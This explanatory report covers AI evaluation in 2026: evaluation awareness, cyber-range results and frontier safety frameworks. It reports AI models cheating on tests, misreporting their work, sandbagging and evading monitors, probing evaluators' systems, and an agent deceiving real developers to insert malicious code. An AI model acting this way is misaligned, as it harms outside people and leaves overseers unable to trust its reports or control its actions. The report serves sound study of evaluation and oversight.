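Counts of how often models write that they may be in a test are hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports roughly 30% more such remarks from Claude Mythos Preview than from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. A model may also recognise a test without writing about it. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, found signs that the model was considering the possibility that it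 was being tested.

For later models, Anthropic has used a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the internal signs of recognition connect to a particular choice the model made. The online writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists the results:

| Model | Share of transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
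| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 29% for Mythos Preview does not belong in this series because it also includes transcripts in which the suspicion changed nothing. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its assessment.

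All these transcripts come from tests that Anthropic designed to provoke bad behaviour, and strange scenarios are easier to recognise as tests than ordinary ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used a more everyday set-up and found that 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found extremely low rates in its tasks. Both sets of rates are minimums because they include only what the models wrote.

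### Why awareness matters more for tests of behaviour

A test of whether a model can find a software flaw still works if the model recognises the test and tries its best, just as students can show what they have learned when they know they are sitting an exam. Evaluators may even tell the model that it is being tested. Recognising the test is a problem only if the model uses that knowledge to sandbag (deliberately underperform) or cheat.

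Evaluators use a test of behaviour to learn what a model does when it thinks the situation is real. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the result does not tell them this. The model could also behave worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* strengthened and weakened the internal signs of test awareness in several open models and found that this significantly changed how safely they behaved, though the effects varied by model.

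A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the online writer peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made hardly any difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one added line on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. A model might also behave differently if it worked out for itself that it was being tested. Still, a tester who saw only the 7% rate would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the added line.

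### Cheating on cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined for cheating had tried to cheat. In the tests, a model had to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was a shortcut to the goal that broke the task's rules or fell outside its scope. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, each from 475 runs.

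| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance could shift each figure by about three percentage points, so the order of models with similar figures means little. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter more.

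The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not part of the puzzle, and probed the testing software for the answer. One puzzle was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system, and set off a security alert. (Later that month, agents in another test acted against real people and organisations, as described in AISI's *Incident Report*.)

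AISI had a language model read the full record of each run to find the cheating. AISI checked this monitor against cases that people had found by hand, but it probably still missed some attempts, so the true rates may be higher. The rates include attempts that failed. AISI reads transcripts before it publishes any score and, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has raised its published results.

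Asking the models what they had done was less reliable. They did not consistently acknowledge their actions, and described them as wrong less than half the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that most would not admit to having done anything wrong, though they often acknowledged the action and maintained that the rules allowed it. AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules.

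The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal their cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model determines when to reason at length. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

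Cheating turned up in tests that AISI was running for other reasons, so the case for taking it seriously does not depend on invented motives or specially trained models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, also found cheating in its own old records. Hamin and Edelman reported in late 2025 that cheating had produced a successful result in 0.3% of the center's runs on one public set of hacking puzzles and 4.8% on an internal one. On the internal set, models had crashed the target server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. An evaluator who counted those runs as successes would have credited the models with a skill they had not shown.

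### When cheating makes the score unusable

Cheating on the hardest tasks can change a judgement of risk, even though a few per cent of false successes may not. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

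| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, but this may make the model look too weak, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

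METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before release cannot establish whether such a model really misbehaves less or just hides it better, unless the testers have deep access to the developer's internal systems.

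In November, peralice found a small example of this problem in Fable 5.2. On tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. At first, even the 10% looked like mistakes by the automatic grader, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. But when peralice checked the account against the code, some of the numbers didn't match.

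## What did the cyber tests of 2026 show about finding the upper limit?

Evaluators can't find the limit of a model's ability with a test that it always passes, even when the model tries its best and keeps to the rules. AISI ran into this problem repeatedly in 2026. At the start of the year, no model had completed either of its two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack or defence skills. By November, OpenAI's newest model was completing a much harder range on every run.

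AISI's earlier tests were mostly capture-the-flag puzzles, like those in its study of cheating. Ghanem (2025) explained in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that the institute was moving beyond these puzzles because they were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do. They also test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines.

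### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An AI agent starts with access to the network but no login details, and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

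In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the range with simulated industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower, but AISI had rightly warned that this did not prove it lacked skill with such equipment.

Epoch AI explains that the earlier version was an internal checkpoint, a copy Anthropic saved before the model was finished. Participants in Project Glasswing received the stronger version. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, and this was true of the checkpoint. An evaluator who tests a checkpoint may therefore underestimate the model that people will use.

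Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. AISI's May post reports three successes in ten for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports two, but this difference is much too small to affect any conclusion.

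AISI cautiously concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was given access. The range had a planted route to the goal, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms.

According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the leading American models were averaging 28.5 of the range's 32 steps by the summer, and the two most capable completed the whole range in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, also completed the range but averaged only 17 steps.

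The range was still useful for testing weaker models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used it alongside shorter tasks to compare open models with closed ones. On the range, the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. On the shorter tasks, it matched models released four months earlier. In 2025 AISI had found gaps of six to ten months. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's closed ones.

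### Limiting the models to keep the scores comparable

AISI's shorter tasks had become too easy for the best models by May. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task that AISI rates as expert level. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

AISI uses these tasks to estimate a time horizon, as METR does for software, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

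To compare old and new models fairly, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on the ranges. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

Without the token limit, AISI can't calculate a time horizon for these models, because it has no tasks long enough for them to start failing. The limit lets AISI keep tracking the trend, but the published time horizons are lower than the models could reach with more tokens. A reader who treats these figures as estimates of the models' best performance will underestimate the danger.

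### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed its security design. The network had separate areas for the company's offices, administrators and researchers, and protections such as encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route to the goal.

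The agents started with a computer connected to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

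| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

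The models also formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this way of working on its earlier ranges, and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could get the models to do. The target systems lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.

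The network was also misconfigured. AISI had intended the agents to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but they could reach protected internal services without doing so. The successes are therefore weaker evidence that the models could have got in from outside. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably on the same network, so the misconfiguration alone did not make the range easy.

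The lack of defenders is probably the most important limitation. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI security team to respond to an intrusion. A good security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra.

Other conditions may have made the models look less dangerous than they are. AISI acknowledged that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The simulated network was also small and tidy, while real companies often have old, neglected systems that are easier to attack. But most companies also rely on cloud services, which the simulated network did not include, so a model that succeeds on it might not succeed against a typical company.

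### What a perfect score leaves open

A test is saturated when the models taking it pass nearly every time, and their scores are then only a lower bound on what they can do. It is also unclear how well an ability shown in one setting carries over to another, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out.

The formula from educational testing, which compares a model's ability (θ) with the task's difficulty, helps explain why saturated tests can't separate models. Suppose a is 1 and two models have abilities of 4 and 6.

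| Difficulty of the task | Weaker model (θ = 4) | Stronger model (θ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 27% | 73% |
| 12 | 0.03% | 0.2% |

On the easy task, the weaker model has an 83% chance of passing ten times in a row, and the stronger one has a 98% chance, so ten runs of each would usually give two perfect scores. On the very hard task, both models would almost certainly fail all ten runs. Only the medium-difficulty task would reveal a difference, and an evaluator has to already know roughly how capable the models are to choose it.

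Zero Energy was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy for both Astra models. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had been the best model on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The harder range therefore revealed a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors, but AISI still doesn't know how much harder a network would have to be to stop the Astra models.

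Even the success rate on this range is uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but by the same reasoning as for a row of failures, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 78%.

Evaluators can still compare models by time and cost after their success rates have reached 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much. Evaluators can also count how many steps a model completes, as AISI did on The Last Ones. Counting steps is harder on a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted route and therefore no fixed list of steps.

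Building new tests also takes time. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will roughly double during the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy, so evaluators have to design for models that don't exist yet. If the range is too easy, models may saturate it on its first use, and if it is too hard, every model will score zero and evaluators will learn little about how they differ.

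### Tests that still separated the models

The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both easy and difficult tests, which makes the effect of saturation easy to see. Its hardest test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also gives results for CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks, and Atomic Challenges, a set of short exercises.

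| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

An evaluator with only the Atomic exercises on network attacks would have seen the newer model improve by six percentage points. But its success rate more than doubled on the multi-stage attacks and more than quadrupled on the Easy part of FrontierCyber.

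Evasion did not improve, although both models had plenty of room for improvement. If the exercises measure how well a model avoids detection, this result matters for Zero Energy, where no security team was trying to detect the intruder. It also shows that a large gain in one hacking skill can come without a gain in another.

The unsolved Elite challenges suggest where GPT-6 Astra's limit may be, but this evidence has weaknesses. Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, and its predictions were not very accurate for AI models, since both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many attempts the models made.

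Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's own experts got further with the model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The difference may come from the targets, from the experts' help in eliciting the model's abilities, or from what each organisation means by "hardened". An upper limit found by one team can therefore be too low even when the team is skilled and the test is difficult.

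OpenAI also had to replace ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can develop working exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but those flaws may have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version. It uses 20 serious flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser, that researchers disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the model's benchmark scores.

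Memory may not account for the whole difference of 61 percentage points. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and with only 20 of them, the choice of flaws alone could shift the score by as much as 20 points in either direction. But the new version left room for improvement, which the old one no longer did. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens.

Even a test that separates models may measure the scaffold as much as the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap. The original ranking would have misled anyone who used it to judge which models were dangerous.

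### The cost of realism

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by giving the agent the tools a real attacker would have, including internet access. This can reveal abilities that a sealed simulation would miss, but it also lets the agent affect people outside the test.

In the summer of 2026, AISI gave agents internet access during a routine cyber evaluation. In a few runs, the agents used this access to act against real systems, which their task did not call for. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

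In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived people on the project to gain approval. Alspach (2026) pointed out in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. After another user identified the code as malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

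The agent, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, had considered whether its surroundings were real. It wrote that the website hosting the project was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the real developers were part of the test and treated them as fair targets. This apparent mistake is the opposite of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

Other organisations had similar problems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases they got in using basic methods, so a model can cause this kind of accident without the skills that Zero Energy tests.

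AISI disclosed its incident in early August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It committed to do three things before resuming them: tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations while they run, and reassess how it designs the tests and their environments. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made these changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation work, though more security work remained.

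The pause limited what AISI could test while OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, which the company had rated "Critical" for cyber capability. AISI could still use simulations, and in late September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Keeping an agent in a closed environment protects outsiders better, but AISI has found that agents can learn more from such environments than the designers intend. In April 2026, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment and took measures to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

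The new controls also limit what AISI can find out. If its staff stop a run because an agent is about to attack a real system, they protect the system's owner but don't learn whether the attack would have worked. Criminals have no such reason to stop, so they may discover abilities that a responsible evaluator cannot safely test.

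## How do capability findings change what developers do?

A developer has to decide how to handle a model before anyone knows the upper limit of its abilities. The leading companies have published safety frameworks for this that state which findings will lead them to take which precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

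The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published five days before the Bletchley summit, called this approach responsible capability scaling. The government suggested that companies decide how much risk they would accept, link that limit to particular dangerous capabilities, commit to precautions at each threshold, and prepare to pause if the precautions were not ready. Thresholds should be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. The government also thought the science of evaluation was too new to catch every risk, so it suggested that companies consider expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour as well. Companies could choose which of the paper's suggestions to follow, if any.

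### From a harm to a precaution

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how the steps fit together. For biological weapons, they are roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI names a harm. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A terrorist attack with a known pathogen could do this.
2. It sets a capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021.
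3. It tests the model. Automated tests come first, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or reviews by outside experts, can then check the automated results.
4. It compares the results with the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes this judgement and also considers how good the tests were, so a score does not settle the matter alone.
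5. It applies the precaution. At the High level, OpenAI promises safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security while it is still developing the model.

The "Critical" level, above High, covers abilities that create a new kind of threat, such as helping an expert design a dangerous new pathogen. At this level OpenAI promises safeguards during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model, because someone could steal the model or it could do damage inside the company. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, and it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

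The process covers only dangers that a company has chosen to track. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. One of its criteria for tracking an area is that it can build tests whose results closely follow the potential for harm. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

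The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that capability tests play much the same role in the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, although the terminology differs. Google DeepMind, for instance, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

### The "cannot rule out" rule

Suppose a company sets a threshold at solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks and applies precautions whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached that threshold. Its new model solves 45%, but the evaluators think that skilled attackers with better tools might raise that score by as much as 20 percentage points. Because the model could therefore reach 65%, the company treats the threshold as reached and applies the precautions.

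If s is the measured score, g the allowance for the elicitation gap and T the threshold, the company acts when

s + g ≥ T

The decision depends heavily on g, the allowance for the elicitation gap. With an allowance of 10 points, the same model's adjusted score would be 55%, and the company could release it without the extra precautions. Nobody can measure the elicitation gap directly, so the allowance is a judgement, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose a small one.

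The rule will sometimes require unnecessary precautions. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous ability would do much more harm than a false alarm. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold, a precaution is worth taking when the harm it would prevent is more than ten times the burden it imposes.

Companies have built versions of this allowance into their frameworks. The UK government had suggested buffer thresholds, set low enough that a company would act before a model reached the level of real concern. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It promises to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best scaffolds available, and to include fine-tuning if it plans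 to release the weights. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI promises to overcome this with better elicitation or to assume a cautious upper bound on its capabilities.

In its first policy, Anthropic tried to quantify its margin as a sixfold increase in scale, but this didn't work well. According to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, both of which Davidson and colleagues had reviewed the year before. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and began to keep track of such gaps.

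### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, the company could use its ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. The relevant threshold was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was clearly unable to do this, so it released the model with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

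The protections include classifiers, which are smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and it tightened security around the model's weights. It published its plans for these measures in October 2024, about seven months before it needed them. A company can act on uncertain evidence much more easily if it has already built the precautions. If it waits for proof before it starts building them, it has to choose between a long delay and releasing the model without protection.

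The decision was less strict than it may appear, because Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. The standard already did not cover model theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May, in a revision it described as minor, Anthropic also removed the requirement to show that it could stop other sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

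### When a model is no longer too weak to be dangerous

Until recently, the main reason to think that frontier models were safe was that they were not capable enough to do severe harm (the inability argument). OpenAI still relied on this argument in April 2025, when it wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards.

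A developer making an inability argument can concentrate on the hardest step of a dangerous task, without showing that the model is bad at everything. Suppose an amateur needs to complete three steps to make a weapon, and has an 80% chance of managing the first, 1% the second and 80% the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.64%. If a model makes the first and third steps certain, the overall chance rises only to 1%. If it instead raises the chance of managing the second step to 50%, the overall chance rises to 32%.

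The Frontier Model Forum calls a test of such a step a bottleneck assessment. For example, if experts believe that amateurs mostly fail at practical laboratory work, the developer tests whether the model can guide them through it. The result depends on the experts being right about where amateurs get stuck. A developer can avoid relying on that judgement by simulating much of the attack with harmless materials and comparing participants who have the model with participants who don't. This takes longer, and the groups have to be large enough to reveal a difference.

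Developers can save work by comparing a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology tests, it probably adds no danger. This works for small models, but developers can't use it to clear a model that is better than everything before it.

An inability argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to trust anyone. If the model can't help make a weapon, it matters little whether a criminal gets around its refusals, steals its weights or gives it bad goals. Once the developer can no longer rule out the ability, it needs a different argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists two: a control argument, that safeguards will prevent harm even though the model has the ability, and an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

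Control and alignment arguments both need different evidence from a capability test. For a control argument, the developer has to attack its own filters and monitors and show that they hold. For an alignment argument, it has to show how the model behaves when it could do damage, which is harder to test because the model may recognise the test. For the risk that a model sabotages its developer, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July allows the case for safety to rest mostly on the model's limited abilities at first. As those limits become harder to establish, Anthropic expects to add internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's propensities.

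### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

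OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. While its tests were still running, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and extended its monitoring.

In a recent accident, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model had not been monitored because the company had underestimated its abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was already using on its public products, but had not applied to this model, and concluded that they would have prevented the breach.

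OpenAI's promise to halt development became relevant. The company paused reinforcement learning, one type of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work. The delay was substantial but not a complete halt. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI was therefore still working out the precautions for a Critical model when it already had a model that might need them.

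OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The system pages staff about the most serious alerts, and they should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

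On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. This conclusion was partly a matter of judgement, because OpenAI's experts and the outside testers at Irregular had got different results against hardened targets. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after first announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

### What the case for releasing Astra rested on

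Since OpenAI could not argue that Astra lacked dangerous abilities, it argued that its safeguards were strong enough and that the model was less inclined to misbehave. In tests that tried to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

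A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore relies on several layers of protection. Classifiers check requests and answers, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. A persistent attacker has to get past all these safeguards without attracting attention, which is harder than getting one answer from the model, though no single percentage measures how much harder.

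The evidence about Astra's behaviour has weaknesses too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controlled what it wrote in its reasoning better than its predecessor did, and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag on tests without detection and sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. This matters because OpenAI now depends more on those monitors. The findings came largely from tests with such instructions, though, and OpenAI's overall results suggested that Astra broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

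Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests did not show that GPT-6 Astra would be reliable elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's tests supported this warning. The model had a perfect score in OpenAI's own test, but it attacked the Institute's simulated software projects more often than its predecessors had.

The safeguards also make the model less useful. OpenAI warned users that extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. It accepted this drawback at launch to protect against misuse, although it wants defenders to use the model to find and repair flaws. It planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions and give more defenders access later.

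### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Such models are dangerous partly because they might lead to other dangerous abilities faster than anyone could prepare for them.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold as it then stood, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The judgement had become more subjective than the company wanted. Anthropic still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It could therefore take much of the precaution without settling whether the model had reached the threshold.

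Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks later. In the July version, a model reaches the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year.

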